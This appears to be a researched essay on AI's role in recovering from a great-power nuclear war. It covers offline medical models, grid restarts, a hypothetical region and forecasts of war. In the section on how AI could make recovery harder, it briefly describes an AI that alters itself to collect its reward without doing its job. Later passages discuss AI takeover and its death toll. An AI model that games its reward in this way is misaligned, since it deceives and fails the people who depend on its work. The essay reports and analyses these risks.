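Sharing out food is a mathematical problem that planners have solved by computer since the 1950s. If officials know how much grain each depot holds, how many people live in each town and which roads are open, an old laptop can work out the deliveries. Getting those facts is harder. A language model could read handwritten ledgers, flag conflicting reports and write instructions in local languages, but it could not detect whether a storekeeper was hiding grain.

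There is some direct evidence that AI can help target aid. During the pandemic in 2020, Togo's government used machine learning on satellite images and phone records to choose poor people for emergency payments, which it sent through their phones. Togo had working networks, as did the American forces that used Claude during the war with Iran. Both cases show that AI can be useful in an emergency, but not that it can help people who have lost power and communications.

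In a nuclear winter, farmers could no longer rely on experience to decide when to plant. One simple guide is degree-days, calculated by adding up how many degrees each day's average temperature is above the minimum a crop needs to grow. Suppose a crop needs 1,200 degree-days above 10 °C over a season. A 150-day season that averages 20 °C provides 1,500, but one that averages 15 °C provides only 750, so the crop fails and farmers would have to switch to one that tolerates cold. Farmers could do this calculation by hand. A data centre could also be used to forecast how long the cold would last, but this would require weather observations from places that might have stopped sending them.

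Restarting a grid is a harder problem because most large power stations need electricity to start. Engineers begin with a plant that can start by itself, often a hydroelectric dam, and use it to start others. They reconnect customers in small groups, because a sudden jump in demand can shut everything down again. AI could simulate the order of steps before engineers try it. But it would need backup power until the grid was running, and it could not replace a burned-out transformer.

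### Medical advice from a phone

The most direct evidence comes from tests of medical assistants that run on a phone without a network. Okenla, John and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-First Quantized AI*, tested one for pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. It used a small model with reference text that clinicians had checked. Clinicians rated 150 of the model's answers and accepted 147. In a separate test, the assistant usually answered offline in about 14 seconds on a phone with 6 gigabytes of memory.

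A first-aid assistant did much worse. *HandsOnAid* (Salvi, Muna and Mushfique, 2026) trained a small model on 4,441 first-aid questions and answers and tested seven versions of it on 41 new questions. Four large AI models marked the answers from 0 to 5, where 5 meant complete instructions that an untrained person could follow alone. The best version averaged 2.51 and never got a 5. Eight of its 41 answers contained advice that at least one of the four models judged dangerous. A medical professional who marked a sample of answers gave similar scores.

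Different standards probably explain part of the gap. Okenla and colleagues expected the assistant to tell patients with a seizure or severe bleeding to get emergency care in person at once. That is good advice in peacetime, but of little use if the hospital has closed. Salvi and colleagues gave no more than 2 points to an answer that only said to call emergency services, so their test is closer to what survivors would need. It is also independent of any commercial or charitable product, whereas Okenla and colleagues belong to HelpMum Africa, the organisation whose assistant they tested. But the model Salvi and colleagues tested was older and weaker, so newer ones may do better.

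Searching reference text before answering helps a model, though less reliably than one might expect. *Pocket RAG* (2026) reports 94.5 per cent accuracy in physical first aid for a small Android system that works this way. When Okenla and colleagues compared 74 answers with and without passages from their reference text, the passages improved 11, left 52 about the same and made 4 worse. Another 7 scored lower with the passages for unclear reasons. A correct passage can mislead the model if it answers a slightly different question.

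Small models also seem to be bad at checking their own answers. Salvi and colleagues had one version check each answer for danger before showing it, and its average score hardly changed. Survivors would need someone with medical training to check the advice, or at least a good printed manual to check it against. A manual alone might serve them better than the model, but Salvi and colleagues did not compare the two.

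### Could AI teach people to rebuild?

A large trial gives some idea of how much language models help beginners with practical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading language models, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group the methods.

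The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, but chance could explain that difference. They also got further through the steps of most tasks. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be between 0.74 and 2.62.

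So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Growing cells in a laboratory differs from repairing a pump, so the result is not conclusive about how well AI would teach engineering.

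Both groups worked in a well-equipped laboratory with electricity and unlimited attempts, which would make AI look more useful than it would be to survivors of a war with few tools. But the group without AI could still search the internet. Survivors without internet access might gain more from an offline model, because they would have fewer other ways to find answers.

The trial also suggests that people with relevant expertise would benefit most from AI. Hong and colleagues think that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, while experts can do both. After a war, an electrician who had to learn to run a small hydroelectric plant might therefore get much more from AI than someone with no electrical experience. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, so stored videos of people doing a job may teach manual skills better than a model's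 descriptions.

Rodriguez gives reasons to think people could relearn a lot without AI. The world has 2.6 million libraries, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating generators from car alternators. But she notes that much of what doctors and scientists know is hard to learn from books, and that people mostly lost the ability to build with concrete after the Romans, even though Roman buildings were still standing.

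AI might be especially useful to survivors as a guide to what to save. The first precise metal screw threads took two or three centuries of gradual improvement, but machinists can use one good screw to make many more. Someone looking for scrap metal might melt down the long screw from a lathe without realising how difficult it would be to replace. An AI on a phone could identify such parts before people scrapped them.

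### How AI could make recovery harder

The most serious problem could begin before the war, if people handed so much work to AI that they forgot how to do it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes an extreme version in which AI runs the whole economy and then stops working. The AI might alter itself to get its reward without doing its job, or decide to switch itself off; the paper does not consider war as a cause. People then have to rebuild with their own labour, but they no longer understand the technology and cannot operate the factories. They could fall back to a primitive state while fighting among themselves, which might or might not threaten humanity's survival.

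Growiec and Prettner's model of a fully automated economy shows why output could collapse even if the machines were undamaged. Total output is

Y = F(αK, A(hN + ψχK))

where K is the stock of machines, including computers, and α is how much physical work they do. N is the number of people and h is their average skill, so hN is human thinking. The term ψχK is AI thinking, which depends on the amount of computing (χK) and the quality of the software (ψ). A is the general level of technology. The function F combines physical work with thinking, and each is of limited use without the other.

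In the extreme case, output needs equal amounts of both. If AI supplies 99 of every 100 units of thinking and then stops, output falls by 99 per cent, even though every machine still works. If people had kept doing 20 of the 100 units, output would fall by 80 per cent. The loss would be larger if people's skills had faded from lack of use, because h would be lower too. A war that cut power to the data centres would have the same effect and also destroy some of the machines.

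No country is near this point in 2026, but some of the danger could appear long before a country reaches it. A water company that uses AI to run its pumps might dismiss the workers who know how to run them by hand. If war then cut the connection to the AI, the town could lose its water even though the pumps were undamaged and the workers still lived nearby.

#### Failures and errors that spread

AI could also make many services fail together. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents, which he called "normal accidents", are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another and have little slack. Jackson (2026) applies this theory to AI agents in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper about peacetime, and expects them to make such systems faster, harder to understand and therefore more prone to such accidents.

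After a war there would be even less slack. If hospitals, grain depots and power stations all used the same model, one faulty update could disrupt them all in the same week. Something as mundane as a licence check could also cause disruption, because a program stored on a local machine may still fail to start if it cannot reach its maker's server.

Jackson also argues that countries that adopt AI later but manage its risks better could end up ahead of those that adopt it first. This might be more likely after a war than in peacetime. A poorer country where people still keep paper records and run waterworks by hand could recover faster than a rich one that had automated both.

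An AI model's confident mistakes would be harder to catch when experts had died and networks were down. The model might give the wrong drug dose or misread a chemical label, in the same fluent style as its correct answers. People who have seen it give many good answers may stop checking, particularly if they are tired and have hundreds of patients.

#### Control and new weapons

Whoever controlled the last working servers could decide who used them. A militia might run a data centre for its own members and sell medical advice or harvest plans to everyone else. Officials could also use their control of the servers to extend the emergency rule discussed earlier. Small models on many phones would weaken this monopoly, but they would be less capable than large ones.

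AI could also help people fight over what was left. Software that plans safe routes for food convoys can also find the best places to ambush them, and a model that teaches people to repair drones can teach them to arm drones. These uses seem more likely in the first years than a new biological weapon, which would need laboratories, supplies and trained staff. The trial by Hong and colleagues is slightly reassuring about complete beginners, but it is weak evidence about surviving experts or stronger models. Rodriguez expects most of the violence to end once there is enough food for those still alive. But if AI gave one group a large military advantage, that group might keep fighting to control the others.

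### A region of a million people

This invented case shows how the same machines could help or harm a region. After a nuclear exchange in the north, a southern region of a million people has lost its trade, but its towns survived. It has a hydroelectric dam that still produces 30 megawatts, a data centre that used to draw 25, and 150,000 tonnes of grain.

#### Electricity

The dam provides 30 watts per person, or about 260 kilowatt-hours a year. The average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours a year of all kinds of energy, according to Rodriguez. Suppose the region's water pumps, hospitals, mills and cold stores need 20 megawatts. Running the data centre at full power would leave them only five megawatts.

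But the region does not need the whole data centre. Ten servers could run a large model for its doctors, engineers and officials. If a server with eight AI chips uses about 13 kilowatts, including cooling, ten would use 130 kilowatts, less than half a per cent of the dam's output. The other servers, roughly 1,900 of them, would provide spare parts for many years. Computing would seriously reduce the power available to people only if somebody insisted on running most of the site, for example to train a new military model.

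#### Food stocks

At 600 grams of grain per person per day, the region uses 600 tonnes a day, so its stock would last 250 days if nothing were lost. If poor planning let 20 per cent rot or disappear, the grain would last 200 days. If AI cut the losses to 10 per cent, it would last 225 days, and the extra 25 days could be enough to reach the next harvest.

Suppose a fire had destroyed 30,000 tonnes of the grain. Anyone who visited the depot would have noticed the loss, but the AI still counted the destroyed grain because nobody had updated the ledger. Officials would set rations to last 225 days, and the grain would run out after 180. They would be short by 45 days of food, which is more than the AI had saved.

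#### The next harvest

The region has 100 farming districts. Without AI, each district chooses its own crop, which has a 20 per cent chance of failing. If the crops fail independently, the average harvest is 80 per cent of the maximum, and the chance of losing more than half of it is tiny. AI recommends a crop with a 10 per cent chance of failing. If every district plants it, the average harvest rises to 90 per cent, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the crop fails everywhere and the region harvests nothing.

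A region with little food in reserve should probably reject that plan. If half the districts follow the AI and half choose for themselves, the average harvest is 85 per cent, and the region still harvests about 40 per cent if the AI is wrong. In a real nuclear winter, the same cold would affect every district, so the districts would not be fully independent and the mixed plan would be riskier than these figures show.

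The example also shows a possible weakness in Rodriguez's reassuring calculation about extinction. She assumes that scattered groups would mostly fail for separate reasons. If they all took the same advice from the same model, they would share its mistakes, and many would be more likely to fail together.

#### What decides the outcome

| Condition | AI tends to help if | AI tends to hinder if |
|---|---|---|
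| Electricity | It runs on a few servers after pumps and hospitals have power | Its owners run the whole data centre |
| Checking | People count the grain and experts review its plans | Officials act on its output without looking |
| Skills | Workers can run the water supply and mills by hand | Those services stop when the AI does |
| Variety | Districts try several crops | Every district follows the same advice |
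| Control | Several towns can use the servers and see the same records | One armed group holds the building |
| Backup | Phones, paper manuals and spare parts exist | Everything depends on one machine |

Checking the AI's output and keeping the skills to work without it probably matter most, because they limit the harm from almost any failure. A region that did both could lose the data centre and manage about as well as it would have without AI. A region that did neither could end up worse off than if it had never had AI.

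Without the data centre, the region could still plan food deliveries on laptops and get simple medical advice from phones. It would mainly lose help with unusual problems, such as redesigning a turbine part so a local workshop could make it. Those problems would become more common as imported machines wore out, so the data centre might be worth more in its tenth year than in its first.

### Preparation

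Preparation could improve these odds considerably, and much of it would be useful even without AI. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models how civilisations collapse and recover, describes recovery in terms of the share of knowledge, technology and resources that survives and the delay before rebuilding. It argues that societies can improve both in advance, for example with "recovery kits", stores of essential knowledge that would speed up rebuilding. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway, which holds over a million seed samples, already does something similar for crops.

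An AI recovery kit would need a model, computers that could run it, solar panels, spare parts, and software that starts without contacting a company. It should also include printed instructions, because a manual stored only on the computer is useless to someone who cannot switch it on. Doctors and engineers could check the kit's reference texts before a war, while they had time and could consult one another. The kit should also include videos of skilled people at work, because the beginners in the laboratory trial valued them highly.

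The cheapest way to protect essential services is to practise running them without AI. Water companies, hospitals and grid operators could regularly work without it for a day, and keep enough trained staff to manage without it for months. Governments could decide in advance which services would get power before data centres. Jackson suggests that resilience to AI failures could build on civil defence, in which households and towns prepare alongside national governments. That fits a post-war world well, since national governments might be unable to help.

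Researchers could also test the most important uncertainty directly by asking groups of volunteers to repair a pump, purify water and treat simulated injuries without the internet. One group would have printed manuals, another an offline model, and a third both. If the groups with AI made dangerous mistakes more often, there would still be time to improve the models or spend more on manuals.

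## Would a recovering world handle AI better or worse than ours?

A world recovering from a great-power war would probably handle advanced AI somewhat worse than ours, mainly because its governments would trust one another less. The longer recovery took, the less certain this would be, because nobody can predict what people would value after several centuries. Survivors of a limited war would still have AI or could soon resume building it. If civilization collapsed, the survivors' descendants might develop it again, with records of how the old world built it.

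The question matters most for a war that starts just before superintelligence is developed. In the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse*, OscarD (2026) imagines that the country behind in the race attacks out of fear. The war escalates, a large share of the world's nuclear weapons explode over cities, and nuclear winter quickly cuts the population to below a billion. OscarD asks what would follow because some policies reduce one danger but increase another. Talks between the United States and China on AI standards might reduce the risks of both war and misaligned AI, but sabotaging a rival's project might buy time for safety research while making nuclear war more likely. Weighing that trade-off requires a view of the world after the war.

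### Why it might do worse

Nick Beckstead set out the pessimistic case in *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), which explained why staff at GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, cared about disasters that fall short of extinction. His case starts from the progress of the last few centuries in science, democracy and tolerance, which has no precedent and whose causes historians disagree about. No disaster since that progress began seems to have killed more than about 5 per cent of the world's population, so we have no experience of how a worse one would affect it. A reader replied that the Black Death, which killed a far larger share, seems to have helped the survivors by raising wages and weakening serfdom. Beckstead answered that the plague came before the rapid progress started and so could not have interrupted it.

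Beckstead also describes how the damage might happen. Innovative science relies on know-how that students pick up from experienced researchers, who work in a fairly small number of places. If a war destroyed those places, science might stall for decades, during which a second disaster could strike the weakened world or an authoritarian regime could take root. He thinks a misaligned superintelligence would be significantly more likely if less capable and less thoughtful scientists built it for an authoritarian regime in a violent world than if highly capable scientists built it in open societies.

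The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Better Futures* (2025) that a catastrophe might destroy existing democracies, and he thinks the world now has more democracy than we should expect if history ran again. He also expects the culture after a catastrophe to be less cooperative, less trusting, less impartial and less open to new moral ideas.

Brian Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk is mainly about compromise. In a peaceful world, countries might build AI slowly and give many people's values some weight in it, whereas in a race each would build whatever crude system worked first. Tomasik guesses that the race could make the future 10 to 1,000 per cent worse than the cautious path, but gives no calculation for the range. He also thinks technology is more inevitable than democracy, because conflict forces states to keep up with their rivals' weapons but not to share power.

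The claim about mistrust is the best supported of these, because it follows from rivals having just fought a war and does not depend on a theory of moral progress. The claim that values in general would decline is closer to a guess.

### Would democracy survive?

OscarD thinks Beckstead and MacAskill are too confident. He accepts that a nuclear war would devastate the United States and Europe, but argues that it would do similar damage to Russia, China and much of Africa and the Middle East. Like Rodriguez, he expects Australia, New Zealand, parts of South America and possibly South Africa to fare best. They are far from the likely targets, the ocean would keep their coasts warmer, and those that export food have some to spare. A study he quotes also rates Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as resilient. These regions are unusually democratic, so democracies might have a larger share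 of the world's population after the war than they do today.

This is a good reply for a full nuclear exchange, though he based the list of regions partly on answers from language models. It is much weaker for a limited war, because the states that fought would keep most of their AI developers and data centres, and New Zealand's constitution would have little effect on what they built.

OscarD also argues that if many isolated communities survived, the outcome would depend on which of them industrialised first and spread. He cites *Why Nations Fail*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that "inclusive" institutions, which give many people a share in government, support long-run growth. The eventual winners would then tend to be democratic. But according to a review that Tomasik quotes, the same theory holds that "extractive" institutions, which let a small group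 exploit everyone else, can also produce growth in a country far behind the technological frontier. A society rebuilding from old manuals would be in that position, and could copy known technology for a long time before it needed the freedom to invent.

Memory of the world before the war may be a stronger reason for hope. If rebuilding took decades or a few centuries, people in a country like Australia would still know that their ancestors had voted and might want to do so again. OscarD is less sure this would hold over thousands of years. He also expects moral beliefs, such as the belief that slavery is wrong, to weaken without disappearing.

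He also looked for places where democracy arose without an earlier example to copy. He had Claude list 74 major civilisations and score each on how democratic it was and how much it owed to earlier democracies, then quickly checked the borderline cases himself. This gave about four independent origins: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois, and Tlaxcala in what is now Mexico. He concludes that at least one of a few dozen separate post-war states would probably develop some democratic features. If each of 50 states had a 5 per cent chance, for example, the chance that at least one did would be 92 per cent. But he calls this weak evidence, since it is hard to judge how democratic an ancient state was or whether it had copied another. One democracy among 50 states might also make little difference if a different state built superintelligence.

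On values more broadly, he grants that ruthless people might do best at first by looting, but thinks that over several years, groups that worked together would probably survive better than people on their own. That seems right, but cooperation inside a group can go with hatred of outsiders. Tomasik warns that a rebuilding society might keep internal peace through authoritarian rule or fierce loyalty to its own members. Safe AI would depend more on cooperation between such groups than within them, and war does the most damage to cooperation between groups.

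OscarD expects a post-collapse world's values to be roughly as good as today's, and agrees that such a world would on average be less democratic than ours. His main criticism is that nobody has good reason to be very confident either way.

### Bad values at the wrong moment

David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a nuclear winter, replied to OscarD that eventual recovery may not be enough. The world could become more vulnerable to a global totalitarian regime that never ended. And even if values were worse only temporarily, people might build those values into AI during that period, and the AI could make them permanent.

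The outcome therefore depends heavily on when AI arrives. Suppose that a war leaves a dictatorship in charge of the leading AI programme, and that each year it has a 3 per cent chance of giving way to a democracy. The chance that it has done so is 37 per cent after 15 years and 95 per cent after a century. A dictatorship will therefore probably build AI if it arrives in year 15, but a democracy probably will if it arrives in year 100. Even if OscarD's argument about cultural memory is correct, the effect it describes could come too late in the first case.

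The danger of a limited war goes beyond its death toll, because it would leave governments at their most frightened and vengeful while they still had chips, engineers and trained models. A collapse would do far more harm to people, but it would also delay advanced AI, giving the hatred more time to fade.

### Could a war buy useful time?

Some people think that delay could help. A catastrophe might set industry back further than science and moral progress, leaving people wiser by the time they faced superintelligence. In a comment on GiveWell's post, Sören Mindermann pointed out that anyone who expects institutions to be unready for AI may even see a catastrophe as the only path to a good outcome. In the best case, it might allow another few hundred years of social progress.

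Beckstead gave two replies. He doubts that people can prepare for a technology many decades ahead, because they don't know what work it will need or what work others will leave undone. The quality of the people and institutions in charge matters whatever form the technology takes. He also sees no reason to expect that a catastrophe would slow technology more than it slowed social progress, since the same disruption could damage both.

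Another problem with the hopeful view is that the long delay would come before anyone had AI systems to study. The first electronic computers appeared about 80 years before the AI systems of 2026, which gave governments, researchers and the public time to get used to the technology. A recovering world would have papers that explain how to train large models, and perhaps the models themselves. Once it could make good chips again, it might go from simple computing to advanced AI in a fraction of the time. The period when safety research is easiest could therefore be shorter than ours.

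Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, guessed in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) that making superhuman AI safe could take at least 30 years. A commenter on the essay objected that delay helps only if AI is moderately hard to control, because it gains nothing if control is easy and only postpones disaster if control is impossible. The commenter also argued that engineers learn from failures, so they would learn almost nothing during a pause on building advanced systems. Another reader replied that governments also need time to work out rules and spread them across the world.

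A planned pause would let researchers keep working and test existing models, whereas a war would scatter or kill many of them, and any who remained might have to work on weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of an AI takeover was 20 per cent before the war. If the delay cut it by a third, to about 13 per cent, and a more reckless race then raised it by half, the risk would return to 20 per cent, even though the war might have killed billions of people.

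#### Would people learn from the war?

Survivors might become more careful. MacAskill thinks this effect is real but limited. He points out that since COVID-19, the world has not become much better prepared for another pandemic, and confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen. Beckstead adds that people learn narrow lessons. Advocates of pandemic preparation often mention the 1918 influenza, but that outbreak did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons.

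If lessons are narrow, a war over superintelligence should teach people about superintelligence, but it is less clear what they would conclude. Some might decide that nobody should race to build it. Generals on the losing side might decide they should have attacked a year earlier, and generals on the winning side that they should have finished their system sooner. After the Second World War, governments founded the United Nations, as the Center on Long-Term Risk essay notes, but they also began a nuclear arms race. Tomasik thinks wars usually lead to more wars.

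### Yudkowsky's ranking

Yudkowsky's essay in *Time* is the best-known attempt to compare AI with nuclear war. Responding to an open letter that asked for a six-month pause, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI "is considered a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He argued that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such an exchange if that was necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs.

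Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, went further than Yudkowsky's essay. Yudkowsky later explained that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first and that the taboo against doing so still made sense. He meant that countries should be ready to destroy a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He also wanted them to announce this well in advance, because he thinks unclear threats helped start both world wars. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

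He was also once asked on Twitter how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, and he answered that enough should survive to form a viable population with a sustainable food supply, since humanity would then still have a chance of reaching the stars. He deleted the post because he worried people would take it as support for a nuclear first strike. His general position has not softened. A Lawfare review describes his later book with Nate Soares as a call to suspend all efforts to make machines think.

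A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* saw the proposal as a warning against doing something that sounds crazy because a quick expected-value calculation favours it. Others thought a nuclear power would treat the demand as blackmail and refuse, since giving in once would invite more demands, and the threatening countries would then have to back down or risk the war. Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that a government which came to share his view of AI would want to stop too, but then the threat would hardly be necessary.

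Much of the disagreement is about probability. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay put the chance of ruin at about 1 per cent and said nearly everyone would reject the policy at that figure and support it at 50 per cent. Another replied that 1 per cent of eight billion people is 80 million. People also disagree about whether a takeover would kill everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that it would kill about half of those alive on average, with a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. Some people might survive, it argues, because even misaligned AI might care slightly about keeping them alive.

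A rough calculation shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose a policy adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a full nuclear exchange, which would kill five billion people. If an AI takeover would kill all eight billion, the policy saves lives on average only if it cuts the risk of a takeover by more than 6.25 points. Redwood guesses that a takeover would kill four billion on average, which would raise the threshold to 12.5 points. But someone who also cares about future generations might consider a takeover 100 times as bad as the war, because people could recover from the war. The threshold would then be only 0.1 points.

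That last step assumes that the survivors would recover and then handle AI successfully. If they built the same dangerous system a century later and in more of a hurry, the war would have killed billions of people and only postponed extinction. Yudkowsky's ranking is therefore most plausible if survivors either never pursued superintelligence again or learned to make it safe.

### AI as the way out of nuclear danger

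Arturo Macias (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk* that advanced AI is the most promising way to end the danger of nuclear war, so fear of AI should not hold back its development. He thinks political progress is too fragile to rely on. From the 1990s to the mid-2010s the great powers traded more and seemed to be growing closer, but within ten years Russia and China had both moved back towards one-man rule.

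If the chance of a nuclear war is 0.5 per cent a year, it is 39 per cent over a century and over 99 per cent over a thousand years. Macias thinks a superhuman AI could end this risk by proposing better political solutions than people can. In this view, people would accept the AI as legitimate because it would belong to no nation, and countries that followed its advice would get ahead of those that didn't. Less capable AI could still help develop missile defences and food that can be produced without sunlight.

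When readers objected that people would survive a nuclear war, he asked what kind of societies the survivors would live in. He expects military aristocracies, regimes like North Korea's, and lawless regions that their neighbours would invade. He thinks all the surviving states would want nuclear supremacy, and one of them would eventually build AGI as a weapon. He concludes that today's Western democracies should build AGI as soon as possible, because no one better placed to do it is likely to emerge later.

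Macias and Beckstead agree that a post-war world would handle AI worse, but Beckstead wants to prevent the catastrophe while Macias wants to finish the AI first. But hurrying could bring about the preventive war that OscarD imagines. Macias also assumes that an AI without a nationality would have no harmful aims of its own, which researchers cannot yet guarantee.

Macias offers one unusual argument that nuclear war is the greater danger. If AI often destroyed the civilisations that built it, astronomers should see that AI spreading through the galaxy, but they see nothing. Jackson Wagner, who wrote the longest reply, pointed out that a civilisation expanding at close to the speed of light would reach us with almost no warning, so we can learn little from not seeing one.

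Wagner agreed that nuclear war would make the world more hateful and warlike. But he noted that a risk of 0.5 per cent a year adds up to only about 15 per cent over 30 years, and thought AI could easily be more dangerous than that. He would spend a few years on regulation, then about a decade on safety research while AI advanced more slowly. At the same rate, ten extra years carry about a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war, so a peaceful pause looks like a far safer way to gain time than a war.

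### What the models assume

Most attempts to quantify this compare the long-run harm of a collapse with that of extinction. Beckstead multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the probability that civilisation never fully recovers from it. If a disaster that killed hundreds of millions were 20 times as likely as extinction, and one such disaster in 20 led to permanent failure, the two dangers would be equally large. These figures are illustrative, but he thinks the totals are roughly comparable for most risks. He thinks AI may be an exception, because an AI catastrophe might be about as likely to cause extinction as to stop short of it.

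Other models treat history as a series of attempts. Each time people reach technology that could destroy civilisation, they achieve lasting safety with probability s, fail for good with probability x, or collapse again with probability c. After a collapse they rebuild with probability r. If the odds are the same at every attempt, the chance of eventual success is

P = s / (1 − cr)

Just after a collapse, the chance is rP, because people have to rebuild first. Suppose s is 60 per cent and x and c are 20 per cent each. The table also shows what happens if people handle AI worse or better in later attempts than they would now.

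| Assumption about later attempts | Chance of success before a war | Chance just after a war |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery is certain and the odds stay the same | 75% | 75% |
| Recovery is 90% likely and the odds stay the same | 73% | 66% |
| Recovery is 90% likely, but s falls to 50% and x rises to 30% | 71% | 55% |
| Recovery is 90% likely, and s rises to 70% while x falls to 10% | 75% | 77% |

A modest change in how well people handle AI matters more here than a one-in-ten chance of never recovering, and it can determine whether the war improves or worsens the long-run outlook. In more detailed models, the odds can worsen with each collapse because every civilisation uses up easily reached coal, oil and phosphate. A war that burns cities does more lasting harm in those models than a pandemic with the same death toll, because the pandemic leaves useful materials for the next civilisation.

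MacAskill separates the chance of surviving this century from how good the future would be if we did. In his example, the chance of survival is 80 per cent and the future achieves only 10 per cent of its potential. Removing the whole risk to survival would then gain 2 per cent of the value of the best possible future, and so would raising the future's quality from 10 to 12.5 per cent. He does not apply this to war, but the same figures imply that if a war lowered the future's quality from 10 to 7.5 per cent, that loss would be as bad as the entire 20 per cent risk of not surviving. A later paper, *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026), defends the underlying assumption that some futures fall between nearly worthless and nearly ideal. Someone who rejects that assumption will care much less whether the survivors of a war have somewhat worse values.

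In 2022, Denkenberger and colleagues compared spending on AI safety with spending on research into resilient foods, which people can produce with little or no sunlight. In their models, the food research was the better use of money. The result of such a comparison depends on how much lasting damage a collapse does, which OscarD, Beckstead and MacAskill disagree about. Suppose, for illustration, that famine after a nuclear winter and an AI catastrophe are each 10 per cent likely, and that a grant would prevent either a tenth of the harm from the famine or a thousandth of the harm from AI. If the AI catastrophe would destroy the whole value of the long-run future and the famine would reduce it by 10 per cent, the grant does ten times as much good when spent on food. If the famine would reduce it by only 0.1 per cent, the grant does ten times as much good when spent on AI safety.

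*Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* gives the most optimistic estimates. It calculates that if people died out after an asteroid strike, there would be only a 0.05 per cent chance that no equally capable species ever replaced them. This assumes that a replacement takes 132 million years on average and that about a billion years remain for it to appear. If the average were a billion years, the chance of no replacement would be 37 per cent. Tomasik is far more pessimistic, guessing that another species would have perhaps a 10 per cent chance of colonising space, though colonising space is more demanding than matching human abilities. There is little evidence for either estimate, because we have only one example of a species like ours.

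According to the same essay, it would not be surprising if the chance of a nuclear war leading to an AI lock-in this century were below one in 100 million. If nuclear war had a 10 per cent chance, the chance that it then led to lock-in would have to be below one in ten million. That is hard to accept, because lock-in would take only a frightened government, a surviving stock of chips and an AI system that obeyed orders, and none of these seems anywhere near that unlikely after a limited war.

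## How likely are these worlds, and how good is the evidence?

Nobody seems to have published a probability for a great-power war that leaves advanced AI in the world. Current forecasts imply a roughly 4 to 10 per cent chance that such a war will start after AI becomes advanced but before 2050. That range depends on one high estimate of the risk of war, and using the lowest estimate instead would reduce it to well under 1 per cent.

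### Forecasts of war

The most careful forecasts are about nuclear war. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. A sample of the American public said 10 per cent.

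This is not quite the same as the chance of a great-power war. The participants thought five rivalries contributed fairly evenly to the risk, and two of those, India–Pakistan and Israel–Iran, do not directly set great powers against each other. A conventional war over Taiwan would not count, however destructive.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, has a broader question, *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* In September 2026, about 3,300 forecasters put the chance at 22 per cent, down from 25 per cent in June. To count, the war must kill at least 10 million people, according to the definition reproduced in Mantic's *When will World War Three start*. The nuclear survey used the same death toll, so the size of the war cannot explain why the Metaculus figure is so much higher. Either Metaculus users expect most world wars to kill that many people without nuclear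 weapons, or they are more pessimistic than the experts. By October 2025, 406 users had answered a narrower question, AlyssaStevens's *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (2021), and they put the chance at only 10 per cent.

These forecasts cover different periods, so it helps to convert them to yearly rates. If P is the chance over n years and the risk is constant, the yearly risk is

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

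| Who and when | Event | Chance | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | The same | 1% | 0.05% |
| American public, 2024 | The same | 10% | 0.5% |
| Experts in a 2022 tournament | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters in that tournament | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
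| Metaculus users, September 2026 | World war before 2050 | 22% | 1.1% |

Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* puts the yearly nuclear risk at about 0.092 per cent, based on the answers of 117 experts and 43 superforecasters. At that rate, the risk over a century is about 9 per cent.

Some surveys produce more alarming figures because they count how many people expect a war and do not measure its probability. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40 per cent of 447 strategists expected a world war within ten years. If all of them had raised their estimate of the chance from 45 to 55 per cent, the share "expecting" a war would have jumped from zero to 100 per cent. Such answers can also change quickly. The share expecting anyone to use nuclear weapons within ten years fell from 48 per cent in the previous year's survey, the Atlantic Council's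 *Welcome to 2035*, to 22 per cent in this one.

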